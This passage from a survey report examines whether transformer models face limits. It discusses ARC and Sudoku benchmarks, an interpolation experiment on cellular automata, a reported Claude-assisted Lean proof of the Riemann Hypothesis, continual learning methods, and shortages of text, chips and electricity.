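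Ingram and Merritt find stronger support in ViTARC, an earlier study by Li and colleagues that trained a separate transformer on each of 400 puzzles, with up to a million examples per puzzle. These transformers solved 77.7% of cases on the kinds of puzzle that Ingram and Merritt expect to suit transformers, and 51.9% on the kinds they expect to suit them least, which need repeated steps or search. On one puzzle about packing shapes into a space, the transformer still solved 0% of cases after a million examples.

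With a million examples, a shortage of similar data is unlikely to explain the failure on that one puzzle, so the result meets the first half of the two-sided test better than most. It doesn't settle the second half, because the comparison includes only transformers, and a recurrent network might also have scored 0%. The specialist models also solve about half the cases on the supposedly unsuitable puzzles, so on the whole they have not hit a hard limit.

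### Sudoku and small networks that loop

A few small networks do better than large language models on some of these puzzles. TechRadar's *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs* cites tests by the company Sapient Intelligence on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard Sudokus. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 all scored 0%. The article is an opinion piece by the head of Pathway, a company developing an alternative to the transformer. It attributes these scores to the transformer, which, according to the article, cannot keep several candidate solutions open at once or back out of a dead end without putting every step into words.

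Sapient's own Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million parameters, solved about 55% of the Sudoku puzzles after training on roughly 1,000 examples. Its two modules, one updating slowly and one quickly, repeatedly revise an internal state, and the network improves its answer over several rounds. The model learned only Sudoku, whereas the large language models had no special training for the test, so they differ in training data and task as well as architecture. Each module also consists of transformer layers with attention.

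ARC Prize, the organization that runs the ARC tests, examined the same model in August 2025 and confirmed that it scored 32% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark. When its staff replaced the model's two-level design with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score fell by only about five percentage points. The score depended much more on the outer loop, which feeds the network's answer back in for another round of improvement, and on training with many altered copies of the example grids that come with each test puzzle.

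Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the idea further in the Tiny Recursive Model (2025), a two-layer network that loops over its own answer. It has at most 7 million parameters and reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87% on Sudoku-Extreme. The Sudoku version had no attention, and a version with attention scored about 75%. This is one of the few comparisons that changed the architecture and kept the training the same. Attention worked better on the ARC grids, which are larger than Sudoku's 81 cells.

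Ingram and Merritt suggest that recurrence helps because it supplies the repeated steps that a fixed-depth network lacks, which agrees with the theorems on looped transformers. The large models, which scored zero on Sudoku-Extreme, could in principle get the same repetition from their chains of thought. Their scores therefore show that they used those chains badly on this task, and more training on search might change that. TechRadar's author concedes that models with access to code tools can write and run a Sudoku solver but doesn't count this as reasoning, though it is relevant to what an AI system can do.

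### A rule that similarity gets wrong

Gray tested the interpolation argument with a task on which interpolation must fail. A small transformer had to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and that all change at once according to a fixed rule. In the main experiment, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Gray hid the outcome of one of the eight possible three-cell patterns everywhere it occurred in training.

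Suppose 111 is the hidden pattern. Its correct outcome is 1, because it contains three 1s.

| Pattern | Cells that differ from 111 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 1 (hidden) |
| 110, 101, 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 2 | 1 |
| 000 | 3 | 0 |

The three most similar patterns all have the outcome 0, so a method that copies the nearest known case gets 111 wrong. A vote among all seven known patterns also gives 0, by four to three. Giving closer patterns more weight doesn't help. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights at distances one, two and three, the balance in favour of the right answer is

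3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃

which cannot be positive when w₁ is at least as large as w₂. Gray proves similar results for more sophisticated methods, including random forests and Gaussian processes. The choice of hidden pattern makes no difference, because changing any one cell always reverses the outcome.

The training data still contain indirect evidence about the missing outcome. For example, a row that reads 0 1 1 1 0, with zeros on either side, should become 1 0 1 0 1 after one step. Training hides the outcome for the middle cell. After a second step, the middle three cells should read 0 1 0. If the model wrongly predicts 0 for the hidden cell, it gets 1 0 1 instead, and training shows the right answer for all three of those cells. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that the hidden outcomes can always be determined from two steps of such data, but never from one.

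To use this evidence, the network had to learn from several steps together. Gray had it predict four steps in a row, passing its predicted probabilities from each step to the next, so that training could use an error at the second step to correct the weights behind the first. After 50 passes through the training data, the two-layer transformer had recovered the hidden outcome in 8 of 80 runs. With 220 passes, it succeeded in 47 of 60 runs on patterns that had failed at first. For two of the eight patterns, some runs learned a different rule. Gray analysed two of the fully successful networks and found that they computed the odd-or-even rule itself.

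The training method mattered a lot for a more complicated rule with 32 patterns, of which Gray hid eight. Passing probabilities forward gave the transformer 96.7% accuracy on the hidden patterns. Rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 before passing it on gave 65.5%, and training on single steps gave 63.1%, hardly better than the 62.5% from always guessing the more common outcome. A convolutional network, whose architecture suited the task because it looks only at neighbouring cells, learned the rule more easily and reached 100%, but the transformer came close.

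Ordinary language-model training uses teacher forcing, so a wrong prediction doesn't spoil the next input. In this respect it resembles the unsuccessful single-step version. Gray therefore ran a second experiment with standard next-token training. The model received five whole numbers, a, b, c, d and u. It had to work out which two operations turn a, b and c into d, and then apply the same two operations with u in place of c. Seven operations give 49 ordered pairs, and Gray left one pair out of training at a time. On the four left-out pairs he analysed in detail, accuracy was between 28% and 73%, compared with at most 18% for the interpolation methods. Accuracy fell to between 6% and 33% when the model did not write the intermediate steps. However, the model had seen each operation in other pairs during training, and no proof rules out interpolation here.

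These results refute the claim that a transformer can only interpolate. Gray acknowledges that they don't show how often large language models do more than interpolate, because the networks were tiny, the data were artificial and free of noise, and a possible ability may never develop in practice. He also accepts that transformers often fail on inputs longer than those they trained on, as Dziri and colleagues found with multiplication. In the main experiment, accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near zero until accuracy on the visible patterns passed about 85%, and then rose sharply. Gray speculates that large models may pass similar thresholds one subject at a time, in which case a plateau in test scores would be a poor predictor of later progress.

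### Scores from 2025 and 2026

A plateau on ARC's tests can end quickly. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, scores verified by ARC Prize rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. Ingram and Merritt published their claim of an architectural ceiling in the middle of this period. Their model solved 0.34% of the ARC-AGI-2 test set, but it had only 1.7 million parameters and wrote no chain of thought.

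ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Both models used the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% the same day, 37 points higher, with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

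Part of the rise could still come from training on more puzzles like those in the tests. The re-arc program, which supplied Ingram and Merritt's training data, generates unlimited examples of all 400 original ARC training puzzles, and developers can train on such examples. Keeping test puzzles hidden makes memorization harder, but it doesn't reveal how similar a company's private training data was to them. Open mathematical problems are a cleaner test because nobody had a solution to include in the training text.

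### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he said he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

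They reported four checks:

- The statement of the hypothesis comes from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, where experts in number theory had already vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof is exactly that statement.
- Several separate programs accepted the proof, including two that come with their own proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

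The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalized version, on which many other results depend. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic rewrote the proof of both versions in about 76,000 lines, again with Claude. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shorter code and found no errors.

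The evidence about Claude's share of the work comes mainly from Alpöge and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a similar problem in a simpler setting. One of the method's techniques doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced it with a chain of transformations and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me" and that he had not yet mastered some of its work. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the Riemann Hypothesis, told AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find such a proof, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

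The proof can't be a copy of something in the training text. Claude may have recombined known techniques under expert direction, and its use of Stepanov's method supports that reading, but human mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known techniques. If recombination can settle a problem that stood for 167 years, then a model that recombines patterns won't necessarily plateau soon. The interpolation argument predicts a ceiling only if "interpolation" has the narrow meaning that Gray tested, and his experiment contradicts that version of the argument.

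Lean's checking contributed a lot to the result. Without a checker, a writer would have to make no more than about one error per 25 million lines to have an even chance of getting all 17 million right. The proof is therefore poor evidence about subjects in which no program can check whether a step is valid.

The November proof followed other results that year. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra. In August, an unreleased version of Claude raised a lower bound in a question closely related to the Riemann Hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic saying it did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself.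 Anthropic may have been right about the techniques, since the November proof used a different approach. The newsletter thezvi also reports that Anthropic has proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, but it gives this only a single line, which is much weaker evidence than the Riemann certificate.

### Successes of undisclosed designs

Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the full architectures of their leading models. These models are probably transformers in the broad sense, since most leading general-purpose models are, but they could use recurrent layers in place of some attention layers, or run the same layers repeatedly. If so, their successes would be weak evidence of what the unmodified transformer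 can do.

Even when the architecture is known, a high score reflects the performance of the whole system. According to Anthropic's account of another project, many copies of Claude wrote a Lean version of the existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They worked in parallel for eleven days in a purpose-built harness, writing statements and checking one another's. People contributed occasional comments and the one-line statement of the theorem. Such a system can take as many successive steps as it needs and keep its results in files, so the limits on what its network can compute in a single pass matter much less.

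If the network is a transformer, a success of this kind can still rule out a lower ceiling, because it shows that transformers with tools can reach at least that level, whichever component was responsible. It doesn't show that the transformer was the best choice, since a different network might have needed only a tenth of the compute. We learn less from a failure, because a change of prompt, harness or training may remove it, as happened with the Tower of Hanoi and ARC-AGI-3.

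DeepSeek-V4-Pro's published design is a transformer with compressed attention, so any test it passes is one that a transformer can pass. But DeepSeek changed the data, the training and the attention mechanism together, so the model's scores alone don't show what effect each change had.

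## Learning from little experience and after training

Several prominent critics are more concerned with how models learn than with how well they score on tests after training. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, and a new employee keeps improving for years. A large language model, by contrast, needs trillions of tokens of text, and its weights normally stay fixed while people use it.

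The critics make three complaints. The first is poor sample efficiency, meaning models need far more examples than people to learn the same thing. The second is the lack of continual learning, meaning nothing a model encounters in use changes it permanently. The third is that a system trained mainly on text has no model of the physical world. These problems could have different causes, and a new architecture would not necessarily fix any of them.

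### Why models need so much data

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, he says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. In his example, another student practises for only 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career.

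Language models seem to learn from far more words than children do. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, assumes that a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. Even at this unrealistically high rate, a child would hear only 105 million words by the age of four. Llama 3 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 11.7 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

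But Llama 3 also learned chemistry, law, programming and several languages from that text. Sutskever accepts that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model, though he thinks the teenager knows it more deeply. It would be fairer to compare how much data each needs to learn a new skill, given what each already has. People start with what evolution has built into them, which Sutskever thinks may explain much of their skill at seeing and moving. It may also explain part of learning to drive, since he believes he could recognize cars well enough for driving when he was five. Evolution is a poor explanation for skill at mathematics and programming, which are too recent for it to have shaped. He therefore suspects that people have a better way of learning.

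Sutskever says he has ideas about what this is but can't discuss them freely. The causes he does discuss mostly concern training. Companies may model their reinforcement learning exercises on benchmarks, which would produce high scores without broad ability. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model also learns nothing until it finishes an attempt, which can take hundreds of thousands of steps. A value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends, would let the model learn from a bad decision sooner. Sutskever thinks a value function would make training faster but that the model could learn the same things without one. He also says neurons may do more computation than people assume, in which case part of the human advantage would come from compute.

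A different architecture could still improve sample efficiency. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, this would appear as a smaller coefficient B or a larger exponent β in the data term. If β stays at 0.28, matching a transformer's data term with 100,000 times less text would require a B about 25 times smaller. Sutskever's examples don't show whether any other network comes close to that improvement.

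Learning from experience instead of text doesn't automatically solve the problem either. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, reports that Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation, whereas its writer got a driver's licence after about 50 hours of supervised practice.

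### A child's eyes and the text of the internet

Yann LeCun makes a different comparison, counting what a child sees rather than the words it hears. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his calculation:

- text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes (TB)
- vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes (MB) per second ≈ 115 TB

LeCun compares the text used to train a language model with the data a four-year-old has taken in through the eyes, and rounds both to about 100 TB. The text is nearly all that is publicly available on the internet, and one person would need thousands of years to read it. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

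The equality depends on rough assumptions. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reports another version of the comparison, in which each of two million optic nerve fibres carries 10 bytes per second, for a total of 20 MB per second, ten times the rate above. That version also assumed only 10 trillion tokens of text, at about two bytes each, so the child received 50 times as much data as the model. Other estimates put the flow through the optic nerves at 1 to 10 megabits per second, which would give 7 to 72 TB over four years.

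Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A model with Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 needs about 2.8 bits per token to encode text, because it can predict much of what comes next. At that rate, 25 trillion tokens contain about 9 TB of information rather than 75 TB. Video is even more repetitive, since most of one frame reappears in the next. LeCun considers this repetition useful, because a network can learn by predicting one part of a video from another.

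Comparing children's sensory input with a model's training text weakens the complaint about sample efficiency, if the comparison is roughly right. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) divides the 22.4 trillion bits of text used to train an early Llama model by the 47 million seconds that a child is awake in three years, at 12 hours a day, and gets 474,000 bits per second. A child who takes in more than that over the three years has had more raw data than the model, and LeCun's figure of 2 MB per second is about 34 times as much. Children may therefore learn from a great deal of data that isn't text. Visual data can't be the whole explanation, however, since children born blind also learn to speak and reason.

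LeCun's arithmetic supports the conclusion that text is a narrow source. Much of what a child learns by watching objects fall, roll and break never gets written down. But a transformer can also learn from images, sound or video, once software has cut them into pieces and turned each piece into a vector. A shortage of text, which the next section examines, would therefore still leave transformers other data to learn from.

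### Predicting what happens in a scene

LeCun wants to change both the data and what the network predicts. In January 2025, in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he said that language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, complex planning and an understanding of the physical world. He expected a new paradigm for AI architectures within three to five years.

His own proposal is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Suppose a video shows a boat crossing a pond and the training program hides part of it. A network called an encoder turns the visible part, x, into vectors. A second encoder does the same for the hidden part, y. A third network, the predictor, then estimates the vectors for y from those for x. Training reduces

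loss = distance between P(E(x)) and E′(y)

where E and E′ are the encoders and P is the predictor. A network that had to predict every pixel would lose points for each misplaced ripple, although nobody could predict the ripples. A JEPA can leave them out of its vectors and keep the boat's direction.

If both encoders gave every scene the same vector, the loss would be zero but the network would have learned nothing. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a version of this method for video, guards against this by making the weights of E′ slowly follow those of E, rather than training E′ directly.

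Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. It then used about 62 hours of robot data, according to a July 2026 Chinese commentary from 钛媒体, *AI 没书可读之后，两个 AI 教父赌上了相反未来*. A real robot arm could then pick up and place objects without further training for the task, including objects that, according to *Transformer*, it had not seen before. Sixty-two hours is about as long as a learner driver needs, but a million hours is more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The second stage used little data because the first had used so much, just as a language model can learn a new task from a few examples after training on a large amount of text.

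V-JEPA 2's encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts a video into small blocks and treats each block as a token, and its predictor also uses transformer layers. In this report's terms, JEPA mainly changes the objective and the data, despite the word "architecture" in its name. If V-JEPA 2 got better results than a language model, that would be evidence for predicting scenes instead of words, and it would also show that a transformer can predict scenes.

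Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects to imitation itself. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he says language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He doesn't count next-token prediction as a goal because predicting text doesn't change the world. Without a goal, he argues, a system can't tell a right action from a wrong one.

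Patel replies that a model trained to solve Olympiad problems does have a goal. Sutton accepts that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considers mathematics a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions, whereas it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by observing them.

Sutton's alternative is an agent that acts, sees the result and adjusts. It has four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function, a component that represents the current situation, and a model of what each action would cause. Any of these parts could contain transformer layers. Patel summarizes Sutton's position as a claim that scaling must give way to "some new architecture", but in the interview Sutton himself objects to learning from human examples and to gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, which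 he says does nothing to make a network generalize well.

### Frozen weights and forgetting

Jerry Tworek worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 before leaving in January 2026. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* reports his view that models have no good way to update their knowledge after a failure. Tworek would not call a system AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck. He calls AI training a "fundamentally fragile process" and considers human learning robust.

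Tworek's diagnosis covers both training and architecture. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* says that his new company is developing learning algorithms beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, along with architectures meant to scale better than transformers. These aims don't establish which of the two changes a model needs in order to learn from failure.

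Sutton thinks a model has to learn while it is being used because the world is too large for developers to teach it everything beforehand. Developers can't know what a particular client will prefer or how a particular office works. People become useful in a job by learning such details as they go.

The transformer architecture does not require a model's weights to stay fixed after training. A developer can run the same training procedure after release, and a recurrent network's weights would also stay fixed without further training. But training on new material can degrade what the network has already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

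A network with two weights can show how this happens. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights are 1, so it has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1). We then train it to output 3 for the input (1, 0). The second weight doesn't affect this output, so training changes only the first, from 1 to 3. The network now gives the right output for the new input, but it outputs 4 for the old one. Training on a mixture of the two examples would find weights of 3 and −1, which give the right output for both.

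The forgetting in this example is a learnability limit, because suitable weights exist but training on the new example alone doesn't find them. Replay, which mixes old examples into the training, prevents the forgetting here. At the scale of a language model, replay takes extra compute, and the developer has to choose which old material to repeat.

Networks can also lose the ability to learn new things. In 2023, Sutton and colleagues reported that they had trained a convolutional network on 2,000 tasks in sequence, each of which was to distinguish two kinds of image. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about what a simple linear model achieves. The network had no attention mechanism, so the problem isn't unique to transformers. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly replaces a small share of the least useful units with newly initialized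 ones.

In 2026 Sutton co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2,000-task experiment supports a narrower claim, because it measured how well the network learned each new task, not how well it remembered the old ones.

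### Context as memory

A model can already use new information without changing its weights, by reading it in the context window. Patel tells Sutton that some of this learning happens in a chain of thought, when a model identifies a wrong approach to a problem and switches to another. Software can preserve this learning by saving notes to a file and adding them to later prompts. This can't cause catastrophic forgetting, and a person can read and correct the notes.

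Context length is the main constraint. An assistant that reads 10,000 tokens of messages and documents each working day accumulates a million in 100 working days. At that length, attention accounts for most of a large transformer's computation. Compression like DeepSeek's reduces this computation, and a search program can select only the relevant notes, though it may miss some.

A stored record is also different from a skill. Someone who has read a manual for a musical instrument can't necessarily play it, and a model that keeps a record of its mistakes must work out what to do about them each time it reads the record. Sutton responds that in a system built for continual learning, new information "just goes into the weights".

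### Putting new knowledge into the weights

Developers can limit the damage from new training by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. One common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to each large matrix. For the largest Llama 3 model, a square matrix as wide as the model's vectors has 16,384 × 16,384 entries, or about 268 million. Two thin matrices with 16,384 × 16 entries each have 524,288 in total, about 0.2% as many. Each customer can have a separate addition, and removing it restores the original model.

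Dan Biderman, a co-founder of Engram, told Sequoia Capital that the company's method of training a customer's new material into a model works on any transformer whose weights it can access. This is a vendor's claim, and low-rank additions can still degrade a model's other skills while they are in use. Still, the claim shows that at least one company sees no need to replace the transformer before attempting continual learning.

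Patel has suggested letting the model decide when to train itself. According to the summary in Web Directions' *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, the model would call a training program as a tool, much as it now calls a search engine. Reinforcement learning would reward it when this training helped with problems too large for its context window. Patel also sees in-context learning as a possible precursor to continual learning, if information could carry over from one context window to the next.

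Other researchers build the updates into the network. Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed at the end of 2024, adds a small memory network whose weights change as the model reads. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, as in attention, and trains the memory M to return v when given k. Leaving out a term that carries over part of earlier updates, the rule is

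Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ − θ × gradient of (Mₜ₋₁(kₜ) − vₜ)²

where α is the share of old memory to erase and θ is the size of the step. Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, the key is 1, the value is 4, θ is 0.25 and α is 0. The first update moves the memory to 2, the second to 3 and the third to 3.5. Surprising information therefore causes a large change, and repeated information a smaller one each time.

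The main versions of Titans use attention for recent text and the memory for older text. Behrouz and colleagues reported that the design could find facts in texts of more than two million tokens. But the memory has a fixed size, like the state of a recurrent model, so it can't store text of unlimited length word for word. Its contents would outlast a conversation only if software saved the updated weights.

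Behrouz's later work on nested learning deals more directly with the conflict between old and new knowledge. Poddtoppen's *Nested Learning* describes a model whose layers update at different frequencies, so that some adapt to new context while others preserve core knowledge. If one layer updated every thousand tokens and another every million, the first would update a thousand times for each update of the second. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has praised the idea as a possible paradigm shift, but his praise isn't evidence of how well a large model would retain its old skills over months of use.

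Regular retraining may make such designs unnecessary for knowledge that all users can share. Suppose a developer trains the largest Llama 3 model further on 30 billion new tokens, mixed with 30 billion old ones to prevent forgetting. By the 6ND rule, this takes about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, or 0.4% of the original training compute. Repeating it every week for a year would take about 20%. Training a private model this way for each of a thousand companies would take almost four times the original compute. Small additions or a built-in memory would help most in that case.

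Researchers disagree about how hard the remaining problem is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sutskever agrees with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested it was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Neither statement specifies how much a model should retain, or for how long, before the problem counts as solved. A useful test would give a model months of work in one office and measure its improvement there and any loss of skill elsewhere. Saved notes, retraining and a built-in memory would each get the same compute.

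## Whether compute and data run short first

Progress could slow even if the transformer has no ceiling, because developers may be unable to get enough text, chips or electricity. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the loss stops falling once parameters and training tokens stop growing, even if the network could have improved with more of them. A shortage of compute or data would keep developers from using the scaling laws to make better models, but it would not disprove those laws, as a forum comment in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* points out.

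### The supply of text

Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research organization Epoch AI estimated that the public supply of human text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They left out low-quality text and allowed for training on the rest several times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, about a ninth of the central estimate and a third of the lowest.

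Epoch projected that training sets would use up the supply of usable text between 2026 and 2032. Stanford HAI repeats that range but also reports that leading researchers think high-quality text has already run out. Both could be true, because a developer may have already trained on all the best text and still have plenty of usable text left.

Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repeated text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Their formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful is

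effective text = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

where U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes are worth about 3.7 times the original text, so the repeats are nearly as good as new text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times the original, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times. Since Epoch's 300 trillion tokens already include some repetition, developers can't multiply that figure by 16 again. If it assumes about four passes, sixteen would raise it to roughly 850 trillion. The experiments behind the formula went up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, far below the size of today's leading models.

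In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how much a developer could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. Adding parameters and passes over the text eventually made their models memorize it and predict new text worse. They prevented this with a penalty on large weights about 30 times the usual strength, then averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. Extrapolating to unlimited compute, they estimated that this combination would match their baseline's loss with 5.2 times less text. The gain came from changing how the models were trained, not their architecture. But they measured it on 200 million tokens, and DeepSeek's training set is 165,000 times as large. Their scaling laws predict that the gain would persist with more text, but nobody has confirmed this at the scale of a leading model.

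### Text and exercises made by machines

Developers can also train on text written by other models, but Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that such synthetic data can fully replace human text in pre-training. Models can deteriorate when synthetic text replaces real text, though keeping some real text in the mixture can prevent this. In experiments, mixing the two sometimes made training five to ten times faster, but the finished models were no better than those trained on real text. Saving compute in this way is of little help to a developer who has chips but no more text.

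Better selection of existing text seems more promising. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and credits pruning, deduplication and curation of the training data. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data selection, because the "Think" models also went through reinforcement learning and xAI hasn't published enough about Grok 4 to rule out other differences.

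Reinforcement learning on outcomes can also make up for scarce text, because developers can use programs to generate many exercises with checkable answers, particularly in mathematics and software. The accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to more than 70% during this kind of training.

Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute for each piece of information. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, each attempt supplies at most one bit of information, even if the model wrote 10,000 tokens to produce it. Human text of the same length contains about 28,000 bits at Chinchilla's loss. Most of those bits concern wording, and the one bit from the reward may be more useful than thousands of them. Still, a developer who replaces scarce text with reinforcement learning will usually need more chips.

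### Chips and text compared

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022 and now equals that of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI. New supply is growing somewhat more slowly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales continued to grow at that rate, growth in total capacity would eventually slow to the same rate.

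At the speed Meta recorded, all these chips working together could train the largest Llama 3 model again in about an hour and a half. In practice, the chips belong to many companies, and most of the chips are busy with other work.

Whether such a company would first run short of text or chips depends on the kind of model it trains. With Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a model that used all 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and need

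6 × (15 × 10¹²) × (300 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations

A company with 5% of the world's AI chips would need about two and a half years for this, so it would run short of compute first. But DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 670 tokens for every parameter that a token uses. At that ratio, training on 300 trillion tokens would take only 8 × 10²⁶ operations. The same company could finish in four weeks, so it would run short of text first.

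According to a forum comment in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, text data is "plausibly in some trouble" for training with 2026 levels of compute and will probably be in much more trouble by 2028–2030. The calculation supports this prediction for models like DeepSeek's, but not for dense models trained at Chinchilla's ratio.

### Money, electricity and memory

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will spend more than $720 billion on capital investment in 2026, nearly five times as much as in 2023, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). That is growth of about 1.7 times a year. The computing power of new chips has grown 2.5 times a year, so better and cheaper chips may account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different buyers and periods. If it is right and spending stopped growing,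 the computing power of the chips sold each year would take nearly six years to grow tenfold, instead of two and a half.

Another fivefold rise in three years would bring the four companies' spending to $3.6 trillion in 2029. By comparison, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in August 2026. Investors may keep paying in advance of revenue, but spending can't keep growing this fast for long without much larger sales.

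According to Entrepreneur Middle East's report on the study, electricity is the emerging constraint. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expects about 950 by 2030, an increase equal to 53 gigawatts of constant demand. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, so even if AI received the whole increase, its supply would grow only about 2.8 times. To keep computing capacity growing 3.3 times a year until 2030, chips would have to do about 2.7 times as much work per unit of electricity each year as the year before. Either the agency's forecast is too low or compute growth will slow before then.

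The delays also come from building and connecting the data centres. AI Central's newsletter article *Unforeseen Consequences* attributes them to electrical transformers, the grid equipment that changes voltage, not the neural network. These account for less than 10% of a project's cost but can take up to five years to arrive. The article also reports that 75 projects worth $130 billion stalled in the first quarter of 2026, and that new projects joining the queue for a grid connection won't realistically get power before 2030. Local opposition is another obstacle. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

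A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all leading AI chips. An interruption there could stop growth in compute suddenly, rather than slow it gradually as power shortages would.

*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argues that memory limits how large a model companies can afford to run. A large model must fit in the memory of a group of closely linked chips, or it runs slower and costs more. Nesov puts this memory at 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes for Nvidia's older eight-chip servers and 14 to 20 terabytes for its newer racks. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take 1.6 terabytes, slightly too much for any of the older servers but only about a tenth of a newer rack's memory. The keys and values stored for every user's text take up more memory.

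Nesov therefore expected OpenAI to keep a smaller model as its flagship until it had enough of the newer racks, in mid to late 2026. On this account, a company may know how to train a better transformer and have the chips to train it, but be unable to serve it to customers. A pause in the growth of model size would then be weak evidence of how well larger models would perform.

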